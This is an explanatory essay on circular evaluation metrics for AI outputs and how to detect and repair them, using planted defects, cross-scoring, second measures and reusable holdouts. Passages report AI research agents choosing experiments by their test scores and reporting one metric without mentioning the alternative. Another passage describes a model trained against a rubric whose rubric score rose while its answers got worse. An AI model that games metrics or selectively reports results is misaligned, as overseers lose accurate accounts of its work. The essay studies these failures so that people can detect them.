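This removes the checklist's main fault. If both answers have three bullet points, bullet points can't explain why someone preferred one of them. The final step is a weak test, though, because it reuses the pair that suggested the rubric. Judges with such rubrics also did well on three separate benchmarks, which is better evidence. The method also inherits any bias in the recorded preferences. If people chose the longer answer out of habit, a rubric that rewards length will pass.

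### Can the same data suggest a claim and support it?

Philosophers of science have long argued about a similar problem. If a scientist builds a hypothesis to fit some data, the fit is no surprise, so it is unclear whether the data can also count as evidence for the hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) reviews the debate. *Accommodation* means fitting a theory to known results, and *prediction* means getting results right without having fitted the theory to them.

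Facts used to form a hypothesis can also support it. Ronald Giere argued in 1984 that such facts give no support at all, because they never had a chance of refuting the hypothesis. His argument describes the checklist well, but Colin Howson gave a simple counterexample. Someone draws a ticket from an urn 1,000 times, putting it back each time, and 620 of the draws are black. The person then proposes that between 59% and 65% of the tickets in the urn are black. The draws strongly support this hypothesis, even though they also suggested it.

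Deborah Mayo illustrates the difference between the two cases with a teacher who calculates a class's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test. Whatever the students' scores were, the teacher would have reached an average that fitted them. But a false claim about the average would have conflicted with the scores. Giere confuses a guarantee that the conclusion will fit the data with a guarantee that it will fit even if it is false, and only the second makes evidence worthless.

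Mayo's own requirement is *severity*. A claim passes a severe test if it would probably have failed had it been false. Mayo (2014) holds that severity decides whether someone may use the same data twice. In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), she gives the example of a 1993 van bombing. Investigators traced an identification number on a piece of the van's chassis to the man who had rented it. The number was also good evidence against him, since it would hardly have led to him if he had rented a different van.

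The same requirement rules out other uses. One study compared many features of infant care, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting, and found several high correlations. With so many comparisons, some high correlations would probably have appeared by chance even if infant care had no effect on these traits. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober object that Mayo judges this case by a different definition of severity from the one she applies to the class average. In *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts* (2008), Mayo replies that both definitions express a single idea.

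Her account covers metrics as well as hypotheses. Mayo (2025) repeats her definition of *biasing selection effects*, which include specifying a test criterion in a way that violates the severity requirement or makes it impossible to assess. By this standard, the 20 summaries are excellent evidence that at least 18 of them have three bullet points, because the count would have shown if that were false. They provide almost no evidence that they inform the reader, because they would have passed the checklist either way, giving the likelihood ratio of 1 discussed earlier.

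### Does it matter which came first?

John Worrall rejects the older view that evidence counts for more if nobody knew it when the theory was proposed. Astronomers knew long before Copernicus that planets sometimes seem to stop and move backwards across the sky. Worrall argues that this fact still supports Copernicus's theory, because it follows naturally from the idea that the earth moves and sometimes overtakes other planets. Astronomers who put the earth at the centre had to add special circles to their model to get the same result.

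Worrall helped develop the idea of *use-novelty*: evidence fully supports a theory only if nobody built the theory to fit it. In his later work, the issue is whether the theory needed the evidence. The wave theory of light, for instance, doesn't specify the wavelength of the yellow light from sodium. A physicist can calculate it from the pattern of bright and dark bands that the light makes after passing through two slits. The pattern then supports that wavelength, but only if there are other reasons to think light is a wave.

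Criteria can work in the same way. Suppose the team's goal already requires a summary to report a trial's result. The team then reads a summary that reports a minor result and omits the main one, so it changes the criterion to "reports the main result". The summary led the team to make the criterion more specific, but the reason for having the criterion came from the team's goal. The rule about three bullet points is based only on the summaries.

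Patrick Maher gives an example in which the order of prediction and evidence seems to matter. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results and adds that the next flip will be heads. Another person predicts all 100 flips in advance and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust only the second person about the last flip. The chance of guessing 99 flips correctly is about one in 6 × 10²⁹, so that person probably has some reliable method. But Marc Lange points out that the difference largely disappears if the 99 flips alternate between tails and heads, because anyone can then see the pattern. Worrall argues in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2014) that Maher's account gives the order itself no scientifically significant role.

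John Maynard Keynes had made a related point in 1921. People who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some reason for it, and the weight comes from that reason, so a lucky guess gains nothing from being made first. Likewise, if the team had picked "three bullet points" at random before reading anything, its system could have failed the test, but passing would not have shown whether readers learned anything.

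Order does matter to outsiders, who often can't see why someone chose a criterion. Peter Lipton argued that people who fit a theory to known facts may strain the theory to make it fit without noticing, and Hitchcock and Sober add that they may fit it to noise. Outsiders therefore have reason to look more closely at a criterion written after the outputs. But the date is only a rough guide, and Rubin (2025) describes two cases where preregistering a plan doesn't make it easier to judge how severe a test was.

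### If every standard is a proxy

All of this assumes that the team can check its metrics against its goal. An argument known as "recursive Goodhart" casts doubt on that. Showing that a metric has failed requires comparing it with what people really want, but any written statement or measurement of what they want is another proxy. The reader quiz, for example, tests what its author thought worth asking. A better quiz would also be a proxy, and so would any standard used to compare the two quizzes.

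Scientists once had the same difficulty with temperature, as the philosopher Hasok Chang recounts in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Checking whether mercury expands evenly as it warms requires a reliable thermometer, and at first nobody had one. People started from their own sense of hot and cold and accepted instruments that broadly matched it. They then used the instruments to correct that sense. For example, lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold, but a thermometer gives a single reading.

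In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault checked whether thermometers of the same type gave the same reading when they differed only in details that shouldn't matter. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while the readings of air thermometers matched well even when he varied the density of the air, so he preferred air. Chang calls this kind of gradual correction *epistemic iteration*.

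Regnault made progress without a true thermometer because his instruments could fail the test, and some did. But agreement between similar instruments is not enough. The checklist would pass such a test, since it gives system A about 80% on every fresh batch. Thermometers also had to agree with freezing and boiling water, with people's sense of hot and cold in clear cases, and later with a theory of heat.

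The regress therefore shows that every standard contains errors, but not that every standard shares its errors with the outputs. Suppose two tests each classify summaries as good or bad, and each is right 80% of the time. In some cases the second test copies the first, and in the rest its mistakes are independent of the first test's.

| How often the second test copies the first | Chance that a verdict is right when both agree |
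|---|---|
| Never | 94% |
| Half the time | 86% |
| Always | 80% |

If the tests' errors are independent, both tests are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so they are right in 64 of every 68 cases where they agree. If the second test always copies the first, their agreement adds no information. Neither test is perfect in any row, but their agreement in the first two rows is still informative. By this reasoning, circularity is a matter of degree, and people can reduce it without reaching a final standard.

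The comparison with temperature is limited. Thermometers converged because there was one quantity to measure, but a team may not have settled on what makes a good summary, or its members may want different things. Reading outputs can then help them decide what they want, as it did with the hashtags, and they couldn't have found the answer beforehand by measurement. But they still need a reason for their criteria beyond what the system happens to do.

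### Reading the 20 summaries properly

The summarising team was right to read its 20 summaries. A team may take a criterion from its outputs, but it has to justify the criterion by the goal and test it on other outputs. Suppose one of the 20 summaries reported a success when the drug had failed, and the team considers this error alongside its original three items.

| Possible criterion | Why the team noticed it | Reason from the goal |
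|---|---|---|
| Three bullet points | 18 summaries had them | None so far |
| Cites a source | 19 summaries did | Readers can check a surprising claim, if the link leads to the trial |
| Calm tone | All 20 had it | Excitement can exaggerate a small benefit, but calm can also play down a danger |
| Reports the trial's result correctly | One summary got it wrong | A reader who believes a false result is misinformed |

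The last criterion would be just as reasonable if all 20 summaries had failed it. The team can keep the second once it specifies what kind of link counts, and the third needs rewording, perhaps as "matches the strength of the evidence". The first is a guess that bullet points help people take in information. The team could test this by giving some readers the bullet points and others the same content in a paragraph, then giving both groups the quiz.

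The team can't test the criteria on the same 20 summaries it used to write them. It needs outputs that weren't used to choose the criteria, including some from other systems and some that readers have found misleading. A useful criterion should separate the summaries that inform people from those that don't, whichever system wrote them.

Criteria that come only from a system's failures need the same test, because they distort comparisons in the other direction. In the earlier example with 200 features, suppose every feature is an equally serious fault, and the team lists the ten that appear most often in A's 20 summaries. If a summary earns a point for each fault it avoids, A will score about 6% on those 20 summaries and 20% on fresh ones, while the equally good system B scores 50%. Such a list is a sensible guide to what A's developers should fix next, but using it to choose between A and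 B would be unfair.

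## How can one tell that a metric is circular?

A circular metric is hard to recognise from its results because the criteria sound sensible, the counts are accurate, and a second batch of outputs scores almost as well as the first. Seven checks can expose it. A team can do two of them in an afternoon with only its criteria and a statement of the goal. The other five require edited outputs, a second system or people who can judge quality.

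Scoring fresh outputs is enough to find the sampling share of the inflation, which was 14 of the 44 points in the earlier example. Most of the checks are meant to detect the system-specific share, which was the other 30 points.

### Reading the criteria against the goal

The easiest check is to write a reason beside each criterion that refers to the goal and doesn't mention the outputs. For a criterion that requires a source, "readers can look up a surprising claim" passes this check. "Our summaries usually have one" fails, as does "it looks professional" if the team learned what looks professional from the same summaries.

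The team should also check that each part of the goal has a matching criterion. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a checker is valid when it tests exactly what the task statement declares. The summarising team's checklist demands bullet points, which the goal doesn't require. It also omits part of the goal, since no item checks whether the summary gets the trial's result right.

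Tracing the criteria can show which ones are behind the system-specific share, but not how many points they add. It can't detect the sampling share, because a criterion can have an excellent reason and still be one that this batch happened to meet unusually often. People also easily think of reasons for what they already do. "Bullet points help busy readers" sounds like a reason based on the goal even if nobody has tested it, so it helps to ask someone who hasn't seen the outputs.

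Before scoring anything, the team should also describe an output that ought to fail and name the criterion it would fail. This applies Mayo's severity requirement in advance. If no criterion would catch a calm, well-sourced summary that says a drug worked when it failed, the team learns this before it can be reassured by a high score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a paper on training medical chatbots, builds such failures into the rubric by sorting the criteria for a consultation into a few groups and giving each group a "failure clause". This is a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the whole group fail whatever else the answer contains. The check covers only failures that somebody can imagine beforehand, so it would have missed the goblins.

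Kalaitzidis proposes a more formal version of both checks, a four-step audit for AI benchmarks that he calls Epistematics. He applies it to the proposal for machines that learn autonomously:

1. State the ability that the benchmark claims to measure, here learning from the real world without human management.
2. Identify the theories behind the claim. One of them, cybernetics, treats learning as the constant correction of errors through feedback.
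3. Work out what a system would need if the theory were right. In this case it would need live feedback from its surroundings.
4. Ask whether the proposed test could tell such a system from one that succeeds in another way. Counting the attempts needed to learn a task couldn't, but interrupting the feedback and measuring whether learning suffers might.

A benchmark fails the last step if a system without the required mechanism can pass, or if the test can't single out a system that has it. Kalaitzidis names five ways to fail, including "context blindness", where the test never varies the setting, so a system trained for one kind of task looks generally competent.

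The only evidence for the audit is this one worked example, and Kalaitzidis didn't build a benchmark from it or test any system. He says people should reject the method if its criteria can't separate real mechanisms from imitations, or if they do so no better than standard benchmarks. He also expects independent researchers to reach similar requirements, but he calls disagreement between them "a finding rather than a defect", so that prediction is hard to disprove. The audit needs a claim about how a system works inside, so it suits "autonomous learning" better than "informs the reader", which a team can test directly on readers.

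### Planting defects

A team can also deliberately damage good outputs and see whether the score falls. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this with a language model's answers to 300 clinical cases, before any training. It compared an ordinary rubric, which adds up points for separate criteria, with its own, which has groups and failure clauses.

| Edit to the answer | Change with the ordinary rubric | Change with groups and failure clauses |
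|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase with the same meaning | About +1 | About +1 |
| Name a medical item without analysing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

With the ordinary rubric, deleting the most important advice from an answer changed its score about as little as paraphrasing the answer did. An answer that lost this advice but gained a medical term could score higher than the original.

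This check needs the paraphrase because a score that changes after every edit is no better than one that never changes. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how seven judge models responded to harmful and harmless edits when judging whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Harmful edits made a claim overreach, for instance by changing "in this basin" to "in all basins" or by removing "may". Harmless edits changed only the format, tone or word order. Chen and colleagues set each judge's threshold so that it kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, the judges then kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed them on only 31.9% of the harmful ones. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 56.1% of the harmful edits. Most of the judges were small, inexpensive models, so stronger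 ones may do better.

Three people judged whether each edit changed the claim, without knowing which sentence of a pair was the edited one. They confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to make a claim overreach. They also found that many of the edits meant to be harmless changed the claim, because the model that wrote them had added phrases like "as is well known", which assert something new. In the first batch of 46 padded or lengthened sentences, most annotators saw a change in the claim in 67% of cases. If a model had made these judgments, Chen and colleagues would have been testing models against models and would have missed any errors the models shared.

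*Mubric* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses planted defects to repair rubrics automatically. The idea comes from *mutation testing*, in which programmers insert faults into a program to check whether its tests detect them. A model compared 1,000 pairs of better and worse answers and turned the differences into 201 reusable types of defect. For each new task, one model writes a rubric from the task description alone and another writes a reference answer. The system then plants suitable defects in the answer, one at a time. If neither the total score nor the score on any single criterion falls far enough, a model revises the rubric, and the system keeps the revision only if the new rubric penalises the defects more.

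On 703 tasks, these rubrics picked the better of two answers 57.3% of the time, compared with 49.8% for the best of six earlier methods. Ties apparently count as errors, since some methods scored below 40%. The gain suggests that planted defects reveal real gaps in a rubric, though there is still much room for improvement. The method also uses a language model to judge whether each planted defect makes the answer worse, a judgment that Chen and colleagues left to people.

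Planted defects show whether a score responds to quality, but they don't measure either share of the inflation. A metric can also fail this check without being circular, as the clinical rubric did. The main burden is the time people spend confirming the edits, and the check misses any defect that nobody thinks to plant.

### Good work from elsewhere, and worthless work

A team can test whether a metric rewards quality or mere resemblance to the system by scoring good work from an unrelated source. For the summaries, the team could use some written by health journalists whose readers have already done well on a quiz. Wherever the metric deducts points, either the work lacks something that matters or the criterion only reflects a habit of the system. In the example with 200 features, good outside work would score about 50%, which would reveal the full system-specific share.

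The estimate is rough if there is only one source, and too low if the source shares the system's habits. Someone must also assess the quality of the work independently, which takes the most effort, because a low score might otherwise just mean that the work is poor.

A similar swap can test a benchmark. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a test for judge models, and the harder half of the test used only answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges were often inconsistent on these answers, perhaps because of Gemini's style. When the researchers replaced them with answers from a Qwen model of similar ability, the rate of inconsistent verdicts hardly changed, from 0.388 to 0.386. They report this for only one judge, but it is some evidence that Gemini's habits didn't cause the difficulty.

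At the other extreme, a team can score work that it knows is worthless. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) makes this a condition for using any metric f as a headline figure:

f(empty output) + ε ≤ f(reference system), with ε > 0

The paper tested an AI agent that rewrites database programs for a different database system. One of its metrics compared the behaviour of the old and new programs. Of the first 20 original programs, 11 produced no output, so an empty rewrite matched them perfectly. The project published several headline metrics before checking how an empty rewrite would score, and the empty rewrite beat the agent on all of them.

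Many benchmarks for AI agents give credit for work that was not done. τ-bench tests agents on customer requests to an airline and a shop. An agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). In one of these tasks, a customer wants a refund for a non-refundable ticket, so the correct result is an unchanged database, which is also the result of doing nothing. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) also planted a defect in a successful run by corrupting one database entry. The score fell from 1 to 0, as it should, but an empty run still passed 5 of the 115 shop tasks. In a case from *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026), an assistant read a chapter, stopped without writing the summary and got full marks.

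Random answers can expose criteria that are too easy. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark based on psychology experiments, includes a program that presses random keys. Its developers ran the program ten times on each of ten tasks. After a first round, they tightened two criteria, dropped one and replaced another. In the final round, the program met each criterion in fewer than half of its attempts.

Blank and random outputs are easy to produce, but they often fail to expose a circular metric because they lack the usual traits of the system's outputs. A worthless output in the system's usual style, such as a summary of the wrong trial, is a better test. In the example with 200 features, such an output would score 80%, the same as A's real work.

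The team can also test the procedure that produced the metric by running it on random data, as in the brain-imaging experiment with random numbers. Suppose the team generates 20 summaries by tossing a coin for each of the 200 features, then makes a checklist of the ten most common features. Each of these ten will appear in about 14.5 of the 20 summaries on average, so the summaries score about 72%. New coin-toss summaries score 50% on average, so the procedure has added 22 points, all of them sampling share. This is more than A's 14 points because coin tosses vary more than A's habits do and the team has more candidates to choose from. The test therefore shows that the procedure inflates scores, but not by how much in A's case. It also can't detect the system-specific share, because coin tosses don't consistently favor any feature.

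### Scoring every system on every metric

A team that has access to several systems can build a metric from each and score every system on all of them. It should use the same procedure each time, and fresh outputs for the scores. For systems A and B, the results would be:

| | A's checklist | B's checklist |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 80% | 50% |
| System B | 50% | 80% |

The advantage that systems get from their own metrics is the average score on the diagonal minus the average score off it:

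(80 + 80 − 50 − 50) / 2 = 30 points

The formula works even if one system is better or one checklist is more lenient. Suppose A's quality earns it 5 extra points on both checklists, and B's checklist gives everyone 10 extra points. A then scores 85% on its own checklist and 65% on B's, while B scores 90% on its own and 50% on A's. The advantage is (85 + 90 − 65 − 50) / 2, which is still 30. The formula is inaccurate when scores approach 100%, because these differences no longer add the same number of points everywhere.

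The parsing experiment was a check of this kind. On average, each parser scored (89.16 + 87.87 − 84.86 − 84.42) / 2, or 3.88, points higher against its own key. With more systems, the advantage is still the average of the diagonal scores minus the average of all the others. For the three translation models that ranked themselves first, it is 0.37 of a rank.

The sampling share is the difference between the advantage on old outputs and the advantage on fresh ones. If the team had scored the summaries from which it built the checklists, the scores on the diagonal would have been 94% and the advantage 44 points. That is 14 points more than the advantage on fresh summaries, so the sampling share is 14 points.

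Cross-scoring misses inflation that the systems share. If B shared 90% of A's habits, each would score 74% on the other's checklist, and the formula would give only 6 points. Similarly, Berzak and colleagues could see the parsers' shared gain only because they also had a human key. The work also grows quickly, from two metrics and four sets of scores for two systems to five metrics and 25 sets for five systems. Each metric reflects chance variation in one batch, so a result from two systems and two short checklists is only approximate.

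### Watching a second measure

A metric that was harmless when a team wrote it can do damage once the team starts to optimise it. To notice this, the team needs to regularly take a second measure whose errors are independent of the metric's. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a procedure for training language models in which, every 20 steps, the judge used in training and a stronger judge from another model family score the same answers.

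The second judge doesn't have to be perfect. If it is always 5 points too strict, its whole curve is 5 points lower, but this can't make its curve fall while the other rises. The crossing is a warning even though neither judge gives the true quality.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found such a split when it trained a 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary clinical rubric. The model's score on that kind of rubric rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on criteria that doctors had written and that weren't used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the doctors' two criteria for that case. The planted defects had pointed to this problem before training began. A language model applied the doctors' criteria, so these aren't clinical verdicts, but two judges from different model families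 also preferred the untrained model's medical answers when they saw no rubric.

A second measure is less useful the more it shares with the first. When a judge from the same family as the training judge applied the doctors' criteria, the score also fell, but by less. Mahmoud and colleagues used a reference panel of three judges from different families and counted a criterion as met only if all three agreed. The panel used the same rubric as the training judge, so it could reveal the judge's mistakes but not flaws in the rubric.

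Tracking two measures detects inflation only if it grows. If the summarising team never changed its system, the checklist and reader quiz scores would both stay level, and the original 44 points of inflation would go unnoticed. The team would also have to keep collecting the second measure for as long as the optimisation lasts.

### Agreement, stability and consistency

A metric can be circular even if its graders agree, its scores are stable and its verdicts are consistent, though teams often cite these qualities in a metric's defense. For example, two colleagues who learned to grade from the same 20 summaries will agree about bullet points because they learned the same habit.

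Agreement with published labels can also be misleading, because a judge can match them more often than chance without understanding the answers it compares. Chen and colleagues trained simple programs to predict which of two answers a benchmark labels as better, using only surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. On four public benchmarks, the programs were right 55% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The highest figure was for MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes.

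Repeating a measurement doesn't help much either, because a biased measure can give the same result every time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judge models. One judge, Qwen 3 8B, had a repeat reliability of 0.992 out of 1. Yet when the researchers showed it every pair of answers in both orders, it favoured one position about 69% of the time. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) makes the same point about two judges that repeated their verdicts 97.3% and 92.3% of the time.

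Consistency tests can still establish something. In December 2025 Feng and colleagues published SAGE, a set of tests for judge models that needs no human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to a question in both orders, which makes 30 verdicts. SAGE then calculates two measures:

- *Intra-pair instability* is the share of pairs on which the judge contradicts itself when the order changes.
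- *Weak total order violation* is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. If a judge prefers the first answer to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, no ranking fits.

The second measure gives a minimum error rate, provided that the answers have a true ranking. On the harder half of the test, the best of 13 judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, needed an average of 4.08 changes per question, so at least 13.6% of its verdicts were wrong. The measure doesn't give a maximum error rate, because a judge can be consistent and still wrong. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer answer will get a perfect score on both measures, since lengths form a consistent ranking.

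Feng and colleagues also found that judges with more contradictions made more errors on two benchmarks with labelled answers. The correlations were about 0.8 and 0.9, where 1 would mean that ranking the judges by contradictions and by errors gave the same order. This is good evidence that SAGE can help sort general-purpose judges by ability, but it doesn't show that a consistent judge is fair to every system. When a judge wrote a rubric for each question and used it for all the answers, instability fell by 16.1%. A fixed rubric makes verdicts more consistent whether or not its criteria are good. The summarising team's checklist would produce no contradictions, because it gives each summary the same number of points in every comparison.

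People did badly on the same test, contradicting one another on 33% of the harder pairs, compared with 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers gave the two orders of each pair to different people, so the 33% includes ordinary disagreement. Human labels are therefore noisy, but noise is a different problem from circularity. Averaging people's verdicts removes much of the noise if their mistakes are independent, but averaging repeated verdicts from a biased judge doesn't remove the bias.

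SAGE is therefore a cheap way to reject a judge, though a judge that passes still needs the other checks. A full run costs less than $7, while Feng and colleagues estimate that the same comparisons by human experts would cost about $82,000 and take about 100 days.

### Keeping the history

A reader also can't tell from a finished metric's criteria how they were chosen. Two teams could have the same ten criteria, one because it wrote down ten things that matter and the other because it chose the ten most common of 200 features. Only the second team's score would have the 14-point sampling share.

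In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested how much such a history helps. They studied two AI systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that carry out research projects and write the papers. To keep the systems from relying on known results, the researchers invented a task in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes.

Luo and colleagues gave the systems two equally valid ways to measure accuracy and added errors to the test data that made one look worse. They found no sign that the systems deliberately reported the more flattering one. But Agent Laboratory's choice depended on the order in which the instructions listed the measures. When one particular measure came first, the system reported only that measure in all 20 runs, whether or not it looked better. This choice was arbitrary rather than dishonest, but a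 reader of Agent Laboratory's paper wouldn't know that another measure had been available.

Luo and colleagues also tested how the systems choose which results to pursue or report. They took five experiments from a project and reversed their test scores, so that the experiment with the best training results had the worst test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the experiment with the worst training results before the reversal, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's choices also shifted towards high test scores, though less strongly. Choosing a result by its test score and then reporting that same score is a form of double dipping.

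Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to find such problems in the systems' projects. For each problem, it examined 200 cases, half of which had the problem, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Problem | Correct from the paper alone | Correct with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading choice of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Choosing results by their test scores | 53.5% | 70.0% |

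The records helped a lot in detecting the misleading metrics, but the finished papers were useless. The researchers had to plant these metrics by hand because the systems rarely or never produced them, so real cases may be easier or harder to find. A newer model might do better than the one they used, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but no auditor can find a failed experiment in a paper that leaves it out.

Even with the records, the auditor made too many mistakes to decide cases alone. It caught 67% of the projects that had chosen results by test score, but wrongly flagged 27% of the others. If 10 projects in 100 had the problem, it would catch about 7 of them and wrongly flag about 24 others. Its findings would be useful as a list of projects for people to examine.

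A metric's history should include the outputs its authors read, every version of the criteria with its date, the criteria they rejected and the reason for each change. *CogArena*'s developers, for instance, keep a public record of the criteria they changed after the random key presses. If the metric uses a judge model, *LLJ Cards* (2026) recommends recording its version, the date of access, the full prompt and any plans for maintaining or retiring it. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) also uses saved runs and grading code to check whether a recorded score is still valid.

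Records take little effort to keep as the work happens, but may be impossible to reconstruct a year later. They are easier to trust if the system under test can't influence the scoring. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), AI agents try to improve on published scientific models, and a separate agent calculates each score on data they never see. Another agent reads the full record of every run for signs that they gamed the evaluation.

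### Checking the 20 summaries

The summarising team can apply all seven checks to its original three-item checklist, on which its system scored 57 out of 60. In the table, the figures that involve a journalist, system B or readers are invented for illustration, and the rest follow from the checklist.

| Check | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trace each criterion to the goal | Bullet points have no tested reason, and no criterion covers accuracy | An hour |
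| Describe a failing output | A summary that reverses the trial's result still gets full marks | An hour |
| Plant defects | Reversing the result in all 20 summaries leaves the score at 57, but turning bullet points into paragraphs cuts it to 39 | An afternoon of editing |
| Score good work from elsewhere | Twenty clear, calm paragraphs by a journalist, all with sources, score 40 | Twenty summaries and a quiz to confirm their quality |
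| Score worthless work | One summary of an unrelated trial, submitted for all 20 articles, scores 60 | A few minutes |
| Score both systems on both checklists | On fresh summaries, A gets 92% on its own checklist and 55% on B's, while B gets 85% on its own and 62% on A's, an average advantage of 30 points | Reading 20 of B's summaries and scoring 20 fresh ones from each system twice |
| Track a second measure | Publishing the best-scoring of several drafts raises the checklist score from 92% to 100%, but the quiz score stays at 60% | A regular reader quiz |

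The team could stop after planting defects. That test shows that a false result doesn't lower the checklist score but a harmless change of format does, so no score can show that the summaries inform anyone. The team needs the comparison with B only if it has already used the checklist to choose between systems and wants to know how unfair that choice was.

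## How can a circular metric be repaired?

The easiest repair is to score summaries that nobody used when writing the checklist. The checklist overrates system A by 44 points, and this repair removes the 14 that come from sampling. The other 30 come from A's habits, and removing them requires material that A had no part in.

### Splitting the outputs

If the team has 40 summaries, it can set 20 aside before anyone reads them, write its criteria from the rest, finalize the wording and weights, and then score the 20 it set aside. It will report about 80% instead of 94%. A team with only 20 summaries can still split them in half. If it writes ten criteria from the first ten summaries, about 11 of A's 100 habits will appear in all ten by chance, so those ten will score about 100% on the checklist and the other ten about 80%.

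The criteria must not change once scoring starts. If someone sees a low score for "cites a source" and relaxes the criterion to "mentions a source", the checklist is now partly based on the second half of the outputs, so that half can no longer be used to test it.

### Why a held-out set wears out

People rarely stop at one score. Suppose a colleague locks away the second 20 summaries and tells the team only the total score of each checklist it submits. The team swaps one criterion at a time and keeps each swap that raises the score. Once no swap helps, the checklist will contain the ten most common features of the locked summaries, and its score will be back at 94%. Nobody on the team has read those summaries, but each score revealed a little about them.

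Correcting for many tests is easy if the analyst fixes the list of tests in advance. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, dealt with the harder case, where each test depends on the results of earlier ones. Their reusable holdout puts a program called Thresholdout between the analyst and the held-out data:

1. The analyst submits a function that gives each case a value from 0 to 1, such as whether a classifier labels it correctly.
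2. The program averages these values over the training data, which the analyst can see, and over the held-out data.
3. If the averages differ by less than a threshold, the program returns the training average. It adds random noise to the threshold so that the analyst can't work out the exact difference.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average plus some noise and subtracts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

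An analyst who gets an answer from step 3 learns only that the two averages are close. Step 4 reveals more, so it uses up the budget. The held-out set must grow with only the logarithm of the number of questions, but with roughly the square root of the budget. An analyst can therefore ask a great many questions as long as few of them expose overfitting.

Dwork and colleagues tested this on random numbers. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random measurements and a label chosen by coin toss, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept the measurements that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets. It then classified each case by a vote of the 500 measurements with the strongest correlations in the training data. Over 100 repetitions, this classifier's average accuracy appeared to be above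 63% on both the training and held-out data.

With Thresholdout, the classifier hardly overfitted the held-out data, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points, the size of the threshold. In a second experiment, 20 of the measurements carried a weak real signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout. A classifier that used those 20 measurements perfectly would be right only about 61% of the time, which is lower than the apparent accuracy of the worthless classifier in the first experiment.

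These experiments used looser settings than the proof requires. Under the theorem, guaranteeing answers within 10 points on ten questions, with 95% confidence and a budget of one, takes about a million held-out cases. A team with 20 summaries can still use the idea, but the guarantee won't apply.

A simpler rule suits small teams better. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) proposes that whoever keeps the held-out data should answer only "pass" or "fail", and that the analyst should stop after one or a few passes. Until the first pass, every answer is "fail", so the analyst could have written the whole list of attempts beforehand. If each useless checklist has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 50 will pass is at most 5%.

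However, the test must be one that a bad checklist would fail. If the locked summaries all come from A and the checklist passes if they score above 75% on it, almost any list of A's habits will pass. A better test is whether the checklist gives higher scores to summaries whose readers did well on a quiz.

### Criteria from several systems

The team can reduce the system-specific share by drawing its criteria from several unrelated systems. In the example with 200 irrelevant features, suppose it reads 20 summaries from each system. It could pool the summaries and list the ten most common features, or take an equal number of criteria from each system's own list. The table shows what a contributing system then scores on fresh summaries. An unrelated system that contributed nothing scores 50%.

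| Systems contributing | Ten most common features in the pile | Equal number from each system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 65% |
| 5 | 75% | 56% |
| 10 | 69% | 53% |

The single pile works badly because its most common features are habits that several systems share. With two systems, the checklist gives A and B the same advantage over any newcomer. Taking criteria from each system separately divides the 30-point advantage by the number of systems, much as combining the tests of seven models reduced each model's advantage.

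Even the checklist in the bottom right corner is only fair, because its features still have nothing to do with quality. Good and poor systems would get similar scores, so the team still has to justify each criterion by its goal. It also has to read 200 summaries and get access to ten systems. Those systems may have learned from much of the same text, and neither method removes a habit they all share. A judge from a different model family has the same weakness.

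### Writing the answer key from scratch

A metric with an answer key can be repaired by keeping every system's output away from the people who write the key. In WMT's 2020 comparison of translation metrics, the organisers told the translators who wrote the key to work "from scratch" instead of correcting a machine's draft (Mathur, Wei and colleagues, *Results of the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task*, 2020).

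In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) took more precautions when they commissioned a second German reference for WMT's 2019 news test. Ten professional linguists shared the 1,997 sentences. The researchers prohibited machine translation, and the editing tool blocked copying from the English and pasting into the German. They also shuffled the sentences so that one translator's habits wouldn't affect a whole document.

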